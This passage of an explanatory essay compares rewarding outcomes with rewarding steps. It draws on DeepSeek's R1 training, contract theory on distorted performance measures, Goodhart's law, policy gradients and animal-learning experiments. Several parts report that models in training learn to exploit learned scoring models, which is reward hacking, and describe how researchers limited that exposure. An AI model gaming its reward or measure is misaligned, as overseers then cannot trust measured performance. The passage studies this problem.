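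The second concerned *process reward models*, which are separate AI models that score each step of a solution. Guo and colleagues had tried them and reported three difficulties. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, because automatic judgements may be poor and human ones are too slow to collect in large numbers. And a model in training will learn to exploit the scoring model, which then needs retraining, and that takes more resources. They presented this as a report of failed attempts, not a controlled comparison, and added that others might still succeed with the approach.

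The third difficulty, reward hacking, affects learned scoring models whether they judge the steps or the final answer. DeepSeek avoided both kinds for reasoning problems because they had proved open to it during long training. A learned judge of final answers would also have been an outcome reward, but DeepSeek's researchers didn't trust it. They trained R1-Zero with fixed rules that measured the result and were hard to fool.

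R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. Only the answer and the layout affected the reward, so training did not encourage readable reasoning. For the main version, R1, the researchers started with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. This strategy reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result.

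They also trained R1 on ordinary requests, where no program can check the answer. For these, they used learned scoring models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds, because longer training on those scores could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later updated to cover R1, describes the same order of training. In its interpretation, fixed rules first build reasoning skills that are still fragile, and learned preference scores become usable only once those skills are solid.

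The scores below are for R1-Zero, R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that the company trained more conventionally from the same starting point.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics competition (CNMO 2024) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
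| Following exact instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero did far better than V3 on tasks with right or wrong answers, but far worse at following instructions and handling open-ended requests, which its reward didn't measure. Adding examples and learned scores to the training helped R1 make up those losses, though it scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese competition and the science questions. These scores date from early 2025 and have long been surpassed, but they still show how each kind of training changed the same model.

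Once a method had been found, imitation also passed it on better than rewarding results did. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, by rewarding only right answers, and it scored 47.0% on the American competition. A model of the same size trained to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1 scored 72.6%. The tribe might likewise do well to pay for rabbits until someone discovers nets, then teach everyone to use them.

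DeepSeek made little use of this kind of training for software engineering because, although the results could be checked, testing each attempt took too long. On one set of real software problems, R1 scored 49.2% against V3's 42.0%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. For writing, which had no reliable check, DeepSeek relied on examples prepared by people and trained on rewards only briefly. Ought had expected AI to improve fastest at tasks that engineers can score quickly, and R1's largest gains were on tasks of that kind.

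## The case for setting the reward by how well the measure tracks the goal

DeepSeek's researchers let a score influence training only as far as they trusted it, whether it judged the steps or the answer. Economists who study contracts had put a similar idea into a formula decades earlier. In their view, a principal has no general reason to prefer rewarding results over rewarding strategies, and should weight each measure by how well it tracks the goal.

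### From effort to the best reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied an agent who chooses among several kinds of work, and the formula comes from a simple case of their model. Suppose a hunter can snare grown rabbits, dig litters out of burrows or gather roots. The tribe wants food, but it measures the hunter's work by counting rabbits.

| Work | Food from one unit of effort | Rabbits counted from one unit of effort |
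|---|---|---|
| Snaring grown rabbits | 1 | 1 |
| Digging out litters | 0 | 1 |
| Gathering roots | 1 | 0 |

A litter contains a little meat, but counting it as zero simplifies the arithmetic. Let *f* be the food column and *g* the rabbit column. Each is a vector, a list with one number per task. The hunter's efforts on the three tasks form another vector, *a*.

The value to the tribe is *f*·*a*, where we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. This gives her effort on snares plus her effort on roots. The measure is her effort on snares plus her effort on litters (*g*·*a*), plus noise from luck with variance *σ*². The work tires her by |*a*|²/2, where |*a*|² is the sum of her squared efforts. The tribe gives her a fixed share of food plus *b* for every rabbit it counts. She also bears the same risk burden as in the earlier example, *rσ*²*b*²/2.

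One more unit of effort on a task earns her *b* times that task's entry in *g* and tires her by an amount equal to the effort she already puts into it. She stops when the two are equal, so *a* = *bg*. With *b* = 1, she puts one unit into snares, one into litters and none into roots. *f* has no influence on her effort.

The tribe has to choose *b* with this in mind. The surplus is the value of the food minus her tiredness and her burden of risk. (Her pay cancels out, because what the tribe gives up she gains.) Putting *a* = *bg* into each part gives:

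surplus = *b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2 − *b*²*rσ*²/2

A small increase in *b* adds to the first part at the rate *f*·*g*, and the other two parts take away at the rate *b*(|*g*|² + *rσ*²). The surplus is largest where these rates are equal:

best *b* = *f*·*g* / (|*g*|² + *rσ*²)

The numerator counts only work that raises both the food and the count, which here means snaring. The more distorted the measure, the smaller this overlap and the weaker the reward should be. In the denominator, |*g*|² covers everything that raises the count, useful or not, and *rσ*² is the burden of exposing the hunter to luck. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) derives the same formula for any number of tasks. With a single task and *f* = *g* = 1, it simplifies to 1/(1 + *rσ*²), the standard formula that accounts only for luck.

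In the example, *f*·*g* is 1 and |*g*|² is 2. If luck plays no part, the best *b* is 0.5 and the surplus is 0.25. If *rσ*² is 0.5, the best *b* falls to 0.4 and the surplus to 0.2. With *b* = 1 and no luck, the surplus is zero, because the hunter brings in one unit of food and tires herself by one unit, half of it from digging out litters. A full reward for every rabbit would be right if snaring were the only way to get one.

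The best *b* also depends on the units. If the tribe counted ears instead of rabbits, every entry in *g* would double, and without noise the best reward per ear would be half the best reward per rabbit.

### Noise and distortion as separate faults

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by their distortion and their risk. Risk here is the uncertainty that noise adds to the agent's pay. The formula for the surplus shows how distortion and risk differ.

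If *f* and *g* are drawn as arrows, the cosine of the angle θ between them is *f*·*g* / (|*f*| |*g*|), where |*f*| and |*g*| are the arrows' lengths. Kaarbøe and Olsen follow Baker in using this angle to measure distortion. At 0°, the arrows point the same way, so each task raises the count in proportion to the food it brings in. At 90°, rewarding the count adds no food. In the rabbit example, the cosine is 1/2, so the angle is 60°.

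With the best *b*, the surplus is:

surplus = (|*f*|²/2) × cos²θ × |*g*|² / (|*g*|² + *rσ*²)

The first factor is the surplus the tribe would get if it could see all the hunter's work and direct it perfectly. Distortion multiplies that surplus by cos²θ, and noise multiplies it by the last fraction. A rabbit count with no noise and an angle of 60° keeps a quarter of the possible surplus. Weighing all the food she brings home would be noisy but undistorted, and if *rσ*² were as large as |*g*|², it would keep half, twice as much as the rabbit count.

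If the tribe averaged her results over four periods with independent luck, the variance would fall to a quarter and the weighing would keep 80%. The rabbit count would still keep only 25%, however long the tribe counted. If the hunter didn't mind risk, *r* would be zero and noise would drop out of the formula, but distortion would remain. Holmström and Milgrom point out that their analysis doesn't depend on the agent being risk-averse.

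The tribe can also reduce distortion by adding measures. If it also counts baskets of roots and gives a full reward for them, the surplus without noise rises from 0.25 to 0.75. If it then counts the young rabbits separately and leaves them out of the total, the surplus reaches 1, the maximum. But each extra count takes somebody's time and may add noise.

### What drift does to an unchanged reward

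Suppose the tribe had a perfect measure and set *b* = 1, which was right at the time. Circumstances then change, so that *f* gradually turns away from *g*, and nobody adjusts the reward. To keep the numbers simple, assume there is no noise and that *f* and *g* both have length 1.

The overlap *f*·*g* is then cos θ, and the surplus is *b* cos θ − *b*²/2. The best *b* is cos θ, which gives a surplus of cos²θ/2. If *b* stays at 1, the surplus is cos θ − 1/2.

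| Angle between measure and target | Best *b* | Surplus with the best *b* | Surplus if *b* stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.375 | 0.366 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.250 | 0.207 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.033 | −0.241 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | −0.500 |

Beyond 60°, the tribe would do better with no reward at all. The hunter works just as hard at every angle, and her tiredness counts as a loss of 1/2, but the food she brings in no longer makes up for it. At 75° or 90°, the reward still controls her effort completely, and almost all of that effort goes to things the tribe doesn't need.

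The measured result is also the same at every angle, because with *b* = 1 the count is always 1. A tribe that looks only at the count therefore can't tell that anything is wrong. Early on, at 30°, the tribe loses only 0.009 by keeping its reward unchanged instead of using the best one, but at 60° it loses about fourteen times as much.

A principal who expects drift but can't watch for it has some reason to choose a weaker reward from the start. The surplus stays positive as long as *b* is less than twice cos θ, so with *b* = 0.5 it stays positive until the angle reaches about 75°. But while the measure is still perfect, this weaker reward yields a surplus of 0.375 instead of 0.5.

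When drift instead comes from agents finding new ways to raise the measure, *g* changes and *f* stays the same. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives an example in which the principal values only one activity, but the agent can raise the measure just as well with a second one, which he calls manipulation. Suppose *b* = 1 was the right setting before the agent discovered manipulation. Afterwards, the real work stays at 1 and the effort that goes into manipulation reduces the surplus from 0.5 to zero, but the measured result doubles from 1 to 2, so the agent appears to have got better at the job.

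Holmström also explains why some reduction in the reward is always worthwhile in this case. At *b* = 1 the agent does exactly the right amount of real work, so a slightly weaker reward loses almost none of the value of that work, while any manipulation it prevents is a clear gain.

Holmström's main example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which strongly rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers. This was profitable for years. But the bank tightened its sales goals and measured managers' performance daily, and some managers began to open accounts without customers' knowledge. By the estimates he cites, these accounts brought in only about $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties and suffered far greater damage to its reputation. Under the formula, the bank should have weakened the reward once managers could raise the count without selling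 anything, but it had been increasing the pressure.

### The scientist paid per patent

An agent may also have to divide effort between times when the same work is worth more and times when it is worth less. The economist George Baker, whose model of distorted measures Prendergast borrowed, examined this case in 1992. In his model, the agent can see when work is worth a lot, but the principal can't.

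Let *V* be the value that one more unit of effort adds for the principal, and *P* the amount it adds to the measure. Both change with circumstances. The agent puts in effort *bP*, and if effort costs the same as before and there is no burden of risk, the best incentive strength is:

best *b* = E[*VP*] / E[*P*²]

E is the average over all the circumstances that might arise. Holmström and Milgrom noted that this is the same problem as theirs if one treats work in each set of circumstances as a separate task. E[*VP*] then corresponds to *f*·*g*, and E[*P*²] to |*g*|².

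For example, a company might pay a scientist for each patent. In half the months, she works on something important but hard to patent, and each unit of effort adds 2 to the company's value and 1 to the patent count. In the other half, she works on minor improvements that are easy to patent, and each unit of effort adds 1 to value and 2 to the count. Both average 1.5 per unit of effort, so over a year the count might look like a fair measure.

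But E[*VP*] is 2 and E[*P*²] is 2.5, so the best *b* is 0.8. The scientist puts in 0.8 units of effort in the important months and 1.6 in the others, whereas the company would want 2 and 1. The surplus is 0.8 out of a possible 1.25. Even with the best reward per patent, she works hardest in the months when her work is worth least, and a lower reward would only reduce her effort in both kinds of month.

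The formula compares how extra effort changes the measure with how it changes the target. These effects can differ even when the measure and the target have risen and fallen together in the past. A mild spring brings more rabbits and more roots, so a tribe's records could show the rabbit count and the food supply moving together for decades. But a hunter can't control the spring, and if the extra rabbits she brings in for a reward are all from litters, the count will rise without adding any food. The tribe couldn't have predicted this from the close match in its old records. This is one way Goodhart's law arises.

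### When the best reward is none

In the model so far, a reward for rabbits doesn't make the hunter gather fewer roots, because effort on one task doesn't make the others more tiring. In real jobs, tasks often compete for the same hours. Holmström and Milgrom's example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop work on curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing to teach the basic skills in the tests.

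Suppose nobody can measure the broader skills, but teachers would teach some of them without a reward. If the test has no noise, the best reward for a unit of basic skills is its value minus the value of the broader teaching it displaces. If a unit of basic skills is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of broader teaching worth 1.5 per unit, the best reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the broader teaching is worth 2 per unit, the best reward is zero, even though the test has no noise and basic skills are still worth 1. If teaching one kind of skill makes it easier to teach the other, the best reward is more than 1.

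Holmström explained in his lecture that a principal can therefore encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for it directly, using whatever poor measure exists, or by paying less for whatever competes with it.

Holmström and Milgrom also proved a stronger result, using the example of a homeowner who hires a builder to remodel a home. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, care over details or helpful advice. The result depends on three assumptions: the job is worthless if the builder gives no attention to the unmeasured things, attention to one side of the job replaces attention to the other hour for hour, and the builder is happy to do a certain amount of work without extra reward.

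If the owner pays a fixed price, the builder does that amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix of the two. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed earn more than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job is worthless. A penalty for punctuality would only make the builder work less. The best contract therefore has no incentive pay, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

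The sudden collapse comes from the assumption that hours are perfectly interchangeable. A builder with some professional pride would presumably neglect details only gradually as the bonus grew. But the result fits a pattern that had puzzled economists. Contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive, whereas commercial construction contracts often do. Holmström and Milgrom argued that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledged another explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel a deadline anyway.

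Holmström and Milgrom cite similar evidence from companies. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the same companies typically had no explicit incentives. They argue that a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and will look after it, but a hired manager with a strong reward for this month's sales might neglect it. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own salespeople or used independent agents was how hard it thought their individual sales were to measure. Both patterns fit the theory, but companies that choose different arrangements may also differ in other ways.

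A principal can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing up the work. Holmström and Milgrom found that it is best to group the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the hardest in another, and to attach strong rewards only to the first job. The tribe could reward one hunter for each rabbit and give another a fixed share for gathering roots and looking after the camp.

Removing a bonus doesn't always remove the incentive. Kaarbøe and Olsen observed that a teacher whose pupils do well in tests may look talented, which can lead to higher pay later, and that a school may use the scores to decide who teaches which class. These effects give the teacher a reason to teach to the test even without a bonus. In their model, the agent responds to both the bonus and these career effects, but the principal sets only the bonus. They found cases where a more distorted measure calls for a stronger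 bonus, because the agent is already putting effort into useless work in the hope of advancing their career, and the bonus shifts some of that effort back to useful work.

### Straight-line pay and unknown targets

The formula assumes linear pay, so every extra rabbit earns the same amount. If the agent makes only a single decision about how hard to work, and luck follows a bell curve, linear pay isn't the best scheme. In theory, a principal could do almost perfectly by paying a fixed wage and imposing a terrible punishment for an extremely bad result, because such a result is overwhelming evidence of idleness. But this requires the principal to know the exact distribution of luck.

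Holmström and Milgrom justified linear pay in 1987 with a model in which the agent can adjust along the way. Consider a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far below it near the end of the month, or has already reached it, she can delay sales to get a head start on the next month's target. A constant commission pays her the same for every sale, so she gains nothing by delaying one. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) reached a similar conclusion for agents who can make their results more random by gambling. If the agent doesn't mind risk and the contract can't make the agent pay for losses, linear pay gives the principal the highest profit.

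Linear pay is easier to exploit when the agent knows something about the tasks that the principal doesn't. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an agent who finds one of two tasks easier and a principal who needs a balance of both but doesn't know which is easier for the agent. If the agent knows the reward for each task, no single set of linear rewards will get the agent to work on both tasks whichever one is easier. The principal can sometimes do better by committing to draw lots later to decide which task will earn more. An agent who dislikes risk then works on both, much as students who haven't seen the exam questions revise the whole syllabus. This uncertainty also has drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only if the agent has such private knowledge and dislikes risk enough, and the principal cares enough about balance.

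Prendergast found that the part of the formula about noise also has little support outside the laboratory. The remaining part, about distortion, is harder to test because it involves quantities that nobody records.

To use the formula, the principal must know *f* and *g*. Often *g* is easier to find out, because it depends on how the measure works. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theories of Holmström and Milgrom and of Baker to AI systems, where the structure of the measure is unusually open to inspection, and researchers in reinforcement learning use a similar angle to compare rewards. But *f* describes what each kind of work contributes to the target, which is usually harder to find out. A tribe that knew exactly how much food each activity produced could reward food directly instead of rabbits.

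But the principal doesn't need to know *f* for every hunter on every day. The tribe could weigh everything a few hunters bring home for a week, compare the weights with the rabbit count, and use the result to set the reward for the whole season. It would have to repeat this after introducing the reward, because the hunters will have changed what they do. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* tests for this kind of change by comparing how closely the measure and the goal are associated before and after an organisation starts using the measure. A difference suggests that people have found ways to raise one without the other. The test needs some record of the goal, but not of what people did, which they may have good reason to hide.

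### A distant measure can be a good one

The formula has no term for causal distance. Extra causal steps between a choice and a measure matter only if they add noise or change which kinds of work raise the measure, and they can improve the measure or worsen it.

Suppose a company's owners want profit. Profit depends on customers, competitors and interest rates as well as on the manager, so it is causally distant from the manager's actions, but it measures what the owners want without distortion. (This year's profit may be distorted if they care about the next ten years.) Hours at a desk are almost entirely under the manager's control, so they have little noise, but a manager can work long hours without helping the company. Suppose the angle for hours is 80°, and *rσ*² for profit is nine times |*g*|². Rewarding profit then achieves 10% of the possible surplus, while rewarding hours achieves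 cos² 80°, or about 3%. If long hours usually meant useful work, and the angle were 45°, rewarding hours would achieve half the surplus, and hours would be a much better measure than profit.

For a clerk at the same company, profit may be a hopeless measure, because one clerk's effect on profit is tiny compared with the swings everyone else causes. If *rσ*² is 10,000 times |*g*|², rewarding profit achieves about 0.01% of the possible surplus. The commenter who argued from causal distance would have been right to recommend a measure closer to the clerk's own work, but because of the noise in profit, not the causal distance. A closer measure helps only if the distortion it adds doesn't outweigh the noise it removes.

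People often prefer to be judged on something they control, but Holmström warned that control is a poor guide to choosing a measure. Employees tend to like accounting measures such as costs, which they can influence directly. Costs cover only part of what a company wants, though, so a strong reward for cutting them may do harm because employees can respond to it so well.

His work also shows when a more distant measure adds nothing. Suppose a homeowner's precautions make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes once inside. The insurer should make the owner pay a fixed amount if there is a burglary, to encourage precautions, and cover the rest of the loss in full. The size of the loss is a step further removed from the precautions, and it gives the insurer no information about the owner's behaviour beyond what the burglary already gave. If good locks also limited how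 much a burglar could carry away, the size of the loss would provide new information and should affect what the owner pays.

A principal can also remove some of the noise from a distant measure. Frost that keeps the rabbits underground affects every hunter in the valley, so the tribe can judge a hunter by comparing her catch with her neighbours'. But this adds distortion, because she can now improve her standing by letting a neighbour's snares fail. Holmström gave a similar warning about oil companies. Executives don't control the price of oil, but a pay scheme that ignored it completely would give them less reason to take it into account when they decide where to invest.

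None of this answers the concern about credit in the argument from causal distance. The commenter worried about an agent who doesn't know what earned the reward and may give some of the credit to a lucky charm. The hunter in the model knows exactly how much each kind of work adds to the count, and she chooses accordingly.

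## Whether a reward weakens with distance from the action

The commenter who argued from causal distance claimed that a reward loses influence with every link between it and the agent's choice, because everything that might have earned the reward shares its influence. Whether this happens depends more on what the agent knows, how it learns, and how averse it is to risk than on the number of links.

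### When distance makes no difference

Suppose a hunter doesn't mind risk, knows the odds and gets the full value of every rabbit counted at camp. If getting up before dawn raises her chance of catching a rabbit from 0.2 to 0.3, it earns her 0.1 more rabbits on average. If the person at camp starts making mistakes, counting one rabbit too many as often as one too few, the hunter's pay becomes less predictable, but getting up still earns her 0.1 more on average, so she has as much reason to do it as before.

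Suppose a fox steals half of all catches on the way home. Her average gain from getting up falls to 0.05, and so does the tribe's. With ten such foxes, each taking half of what is left, the gain would be about 0.0001, and the tribe would have almost no reason to want her up before dawn. The reward therefore weakens only as fast as the choice becomes less important.

A link can also weaken her pay without affecting the food, for instance if the person at camp overlooks half the rabbits at random. The tribe can then restore her average gain by doubling the pay for each rabbit it counts. Noise affects the pay formula only through the agent's dislike of risk, and this hunter doesn't mind risk, so neither the noise nor the remedy causes any loss.

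All three conditions matter. The thirty hunters who shared one monthly bonus had a weak incentive because each received only a thirtieth of what she added. Their incentive would have been just as weak even if the tribe had measured their work perfectly.

### A hunter who minds risk

Suppose a hunter can choose between two strategies. Strategy A brings back 10 rabbits with probability 0.2 and otherwise none, an average of 2. Strategy B always brings back 1 rabbit. The tribe pays her one unit per rabbit, and her utility (how much the pay is worth to her) is the square root of the amount.

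- Strategy A is worth 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63.
- Strategy B is worth √1, or 1.

She chooses B, although A would feed the tribe twice as well. She values the chance of ten units only as much as 0.4 units for certain, because 0.63² is 0.4.

To change her mind with a larger reward for success, the tribe would have to pay 25 units for each successful expedition, because 0.2 × √*x* reaches 1 only when *x* is 25. That comes to 5 units per expedition on average, while an expedition brings in an average of only 2 rabbits. If the tribe can see whether she really goes, the defenders of strategy rewards are clearly right, because the tribe can pay her slightly more than one unit for going, whatever she brings back, and keep nearly one rabbit per expedition on average.

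Sharing can also solve the problem by insuring each hunter against a poor catch. If ten hunters go on separate expeditions and divide the catch equally, each gets an average utility of about 1.3, which is better than B. But each keeps only a tenth of what she catches, so if expeditions are tiring, she has much less reason to go.

The tribe rewards both strategies at the same point in the causal chain, when the rabbits are counted at camp, so the difference between them comes from luck rather than causal distance. A longer chain makes the problem worse only if its links add more luck.

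### Learning the odds from results

The hunter in these examples knew the odds. A hunter who has to learn them from her own catches has a harder task, because she must separate the effect of her choice from everything else that affects how much she catches.

The average of *n* results has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. To notice that one strategy beats another by δ on average, she needs σ/√*n* to be a good deal smaller than δ, so the number of trials she needs grows in proportion to σ²/δ². For strategy A, σ² is 16. If B always gives 1 rabbit, δ is 1, and it takes 64 expeditions for δ to be twice the standard deviation of the average. Doubling σ or halving δ would raise that to 256.

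Few hunters would keep going that long. After three expeditions, about half of those who try A have caught nothing. Anyone who gives up at that point never finds out that A is better, so a tribe that judges strategies only by results can turn away from its best one, even if nobody minds risk.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the strongest mathematical support for the idea that distance weakens a reward. It treats factory lines and AI reasoning as the same problem, in which an inspector sees whether the final product works and has to find out whether an early step went well. In a simple case, the work is either on track or off track, and each later step switches it with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.1, each later step shrinks the early step's effect on the final result by a factor of 0.8 and multiplies the number of trials the inspector needs by 1/0.8², or about 1.56.

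| Later steps | Difference the early step makes to the chance of success | Trials needed, relative to no later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 87 |
| 20 | 0.012 | About 7,500 |

So the weakening can be exponential, which is much faster than if a fixed reward were divided among the steps. But the weakening comes from the mixing at each step. If *p* is zero, every entry in the last two columns is 1, and an inspector can judge a step a thousand links back as easily as the last one.

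Emadi also calculates how far back steps can be judged from a given number of results. If each step preserves 90% of the information, measured by a standard statistical distance, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 links back. If each step preserves 70%, the limit is only about 32 links. Doubling the number of results at 90% adds fewer than seven links.

This weakening may matter little to a principal who wants only the final result. In the table, a choice twenty steps before the outcome changes the chance of success by about one percentage point, so the principal loses little if the agent gets it wrong. The loss is greater if there are many such choices, or if the principal also wants the early step done properly for its own sake. Halving a choice's effect on the outcome quadruples the number of trials needed to learn it, so a choice can become too hard to learn long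 before its effect is too small to be worth learning.

### How one reward reaches every step

For an AI system in training, engineers can write down exactly how the reward reaches each choice. The basic method is called the *policy gradient*. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions, and the *gradient* is the direction in which to change the system's settings to raise its chance of success fastest. With a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula is:

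gradient = E[*R* × Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

Here *R* is the final reward, and π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the system takes action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ. The term ∇ log π is the change in settings that would make that action more likely. Σₜ adds up these changes over all the steps of an attempt, and E averages over attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) uses this form of the method, known as REINFORCE.

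*R* multiplies the whole sum, so a successful attempt makes each of its steps more likely by the full amount, whether it has five steps or a hundred. The commenter's picture of a fixed reward split between its possible causes is therefore wrong for this algorithm. However, the algorithm can't determine from one attempt which steps deserved the reward.

Over many attempts, the effects of reward on useless steps cancel out. Suppose a program learns to play the hunter in a simulation. Each morning the hunter gets up early or late and wears a charm or doesn't, with even odds at first. Success has a probability of 0.3 after an early start and 0.1 after a late one, and the charm has no effect. Each success pushes the program by 0.5 towards each of the two choices it made that day. Half the successes come with the charm and half without it, so the pushes for and against wearing it average zero.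 Successes are three times as common after early starts, so the average net push towards getting up early is 0.05 per attempt.

The formula gives the right credit on average, but a trainer with few attempts can't rely on that average. After *n* attempts, the total push towards early rising averages 0.05*n*, while the random push on the charm has a standard deviation of about 0.22√*n*. After 20 attempts both are about 1, so the program may well have learned to wear the charm. After 2,000 attempts they are 100 and about 10. A long attempt also has many more steps like the charm, and in a neural network their random pushes affect the same settings.

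Engineers can run more attempts, but these help less if they are similar. Emadi shows that if the results of attempts from the same starting point have a correlation of ρ, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts give no more information than ten independent ones.

### Delayed food and superstitious pigeons

Animals learn less from a reward that comes late. In experiments that the psychologist G. Robert Grice published in 1948, rats had to choose between a black and a white path to get food. A delay of a few seconds between the choice and the food severely slowed their learning, and with a ten-second delay some rats never learned the task, even after many hundreds of trials.

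Other things matter besides the length of the delay. In 1979, David Lieberman and colleagues found that rats could learn from food that arrived a minute or more after a choice in a maze if something striking happened just after the choice, such as the experimenter picking them up. They called this marking because it seemed to make the choice stand out in the rat's memory from everything else the rat did before the food arrived. In the 1960s, John Garcia and colleagues found that rats learn to avoid a new flavour even if they fall ill an hour or more after tasting it. One explanation is that a rat treats only a few recent experiences, mostly tastes, as possible causes of sickness.

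These results fit part of the argument from causal distance. The commenter thought that credit spreads over everything that might have led to the reward, and an animal that considers few candidates can learn over a long gap. But delay is measured in seconds, not causal links, and some of the effect may be due to forgetting. An agent with a written record, including an AI system whose training data contains every step, doesn't need to remember.

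*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes a more famous experiment, this one on misdirection. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum. Skinner thought the food had strengthened whatever each bird happened to be doing when it arrived, so the bird was more likely to be doing it again at the next feeding. If so, a reward can strengthen behaviour that did nothing to cause it, as with the hunter's charm.

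In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment, recorded the birds' behaviour in more detail and found much less variety. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or moving around the cage, but as the next feeding approached most of them ended up pecking. Early in the experiment, some of these birds had usually been doing something else when the food arrived. Accidental reward can't easily explain why they switched to pecking, which looks more like the normal behaviour of a pigeon that expects food. William Timberlake and Gary Lucas also found little support for accidental reward in the 1980s.

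So the pigeons are poor evidence that rewards create arbitrary habits, though they don't rule it out. The policy-gradient example is better evidence because the random push on the charm follows directly from the formula. The example also shows that such habits should become less common as the agent gains experience, at least while the charm has no effect on the result.

### Working out the steps from the total

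Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, found that under certain assumptions, learning from results is not much harder than learning from scored steps. They compared records of past attempts that give a reward for every step with records that give only the total for each attempt. If learning from results were always much harder, a principal would have a strong reason to pay for judgements of each step.

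The tribe can estimate the value of individual steps from totals because different attempts share some of the same steps. Suppose early starts in the north valley bring in 5 rabbits on average, early starts in the south valley 3, and late starts in the north valley 4. The north valley then seems to be worth 2 rabbits more than the south, and an early start 1 more than a late one. The tribe can predict that a late start in the south will bring in 2, even though nobody has judged any decision separately.

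Jia and colleagues do the same with a larger set of records. They look for a rule that scores every step so that the scores add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. They then use these scores as the missing step rewards and train on them as if a supervisor had supplied them. The rule could still get a total right by scoring one step too high and the next too low. But if many different attempts pass through the same situation, with different steps before and after it, these errors can't cancel in all of them.

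Their theorem limits how far such a rule can misjudge the value of a new strategy. Leaving out constants, the error is at most:

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*N*/*q*) / *n*)

*H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of recorded attempts, *N* the number of possible scoring rules, and *q* the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. *C* measures how well the recorded attempts cover the new strategy. It is the largest ratio of how often the new strategy takes an action in a given situation to how often the recorded attempts took it.

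Before this result, the natural way to get such a guarantee was to compare whole attempts. Suppose the new strategy is twice as likely as the old one to take the right action at each of twenty steps. It is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to take all twenty right actions. If the situations don't depend on the whole history, the ratio for any single situation and action can still be 2, and Jia and colleagues showed that this smaller ratio is enough for the guarantee.

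Three assumptions matter here. First, the records must cover what the new strategy would do, because we can't learn anything about the north valley from totals in the south. Second, the total must be a sum of step rewards, and one of the candidate rules must describe those rewards correctly. Third, what happens next must depend only on the current situation and action, so if an early start helps only in the north valley, the description of the situation must include the valley.

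The first assumption is especially hard to meet for language models. If each word is a step and the situation is all the text so far, two texts never reach the same situation again once they differ. The attempts then stop overlapping, and *C* can become as large as the ratio for whole attempts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a common way of training language models on preferences.

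Even where all three assumptions hold, "no harder" means no harder apart from a power of *H*. Under the formula, keeping the same guarantee with ten times as many steps takes a thousand times as many attempts. The formula gives an upper limit, so fewer attempts may be enough. It shows that distance need not cause the exponential growth that Emadi describes, but it doesn't show that distance adds no difficulty.

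Emadi attributes the disagreement to the coverage ratio, which grows exponentially with the number of steps in the problems Emadi studies and so puts them outside the theorem. Emadi also studies how many results it takes to tell whether a particular step was good, whereas Jia and colleagues study how many it takes to choose a good strategy. An agent can often choose a good strategy without being able to tell whether a particular step was good, because misjudging a step that hardly affects the total does little harm.

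The theorem applies to existing records. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has to explore for itself and found a similar near-equivalence, again provided that a manageable set of situations covers everything its strategies might do. But they also built problems in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with *d*, the number of unknown quantities in the reward, if the agent sees only the total reward, and with the square of *d* if it sees the reward for each step.

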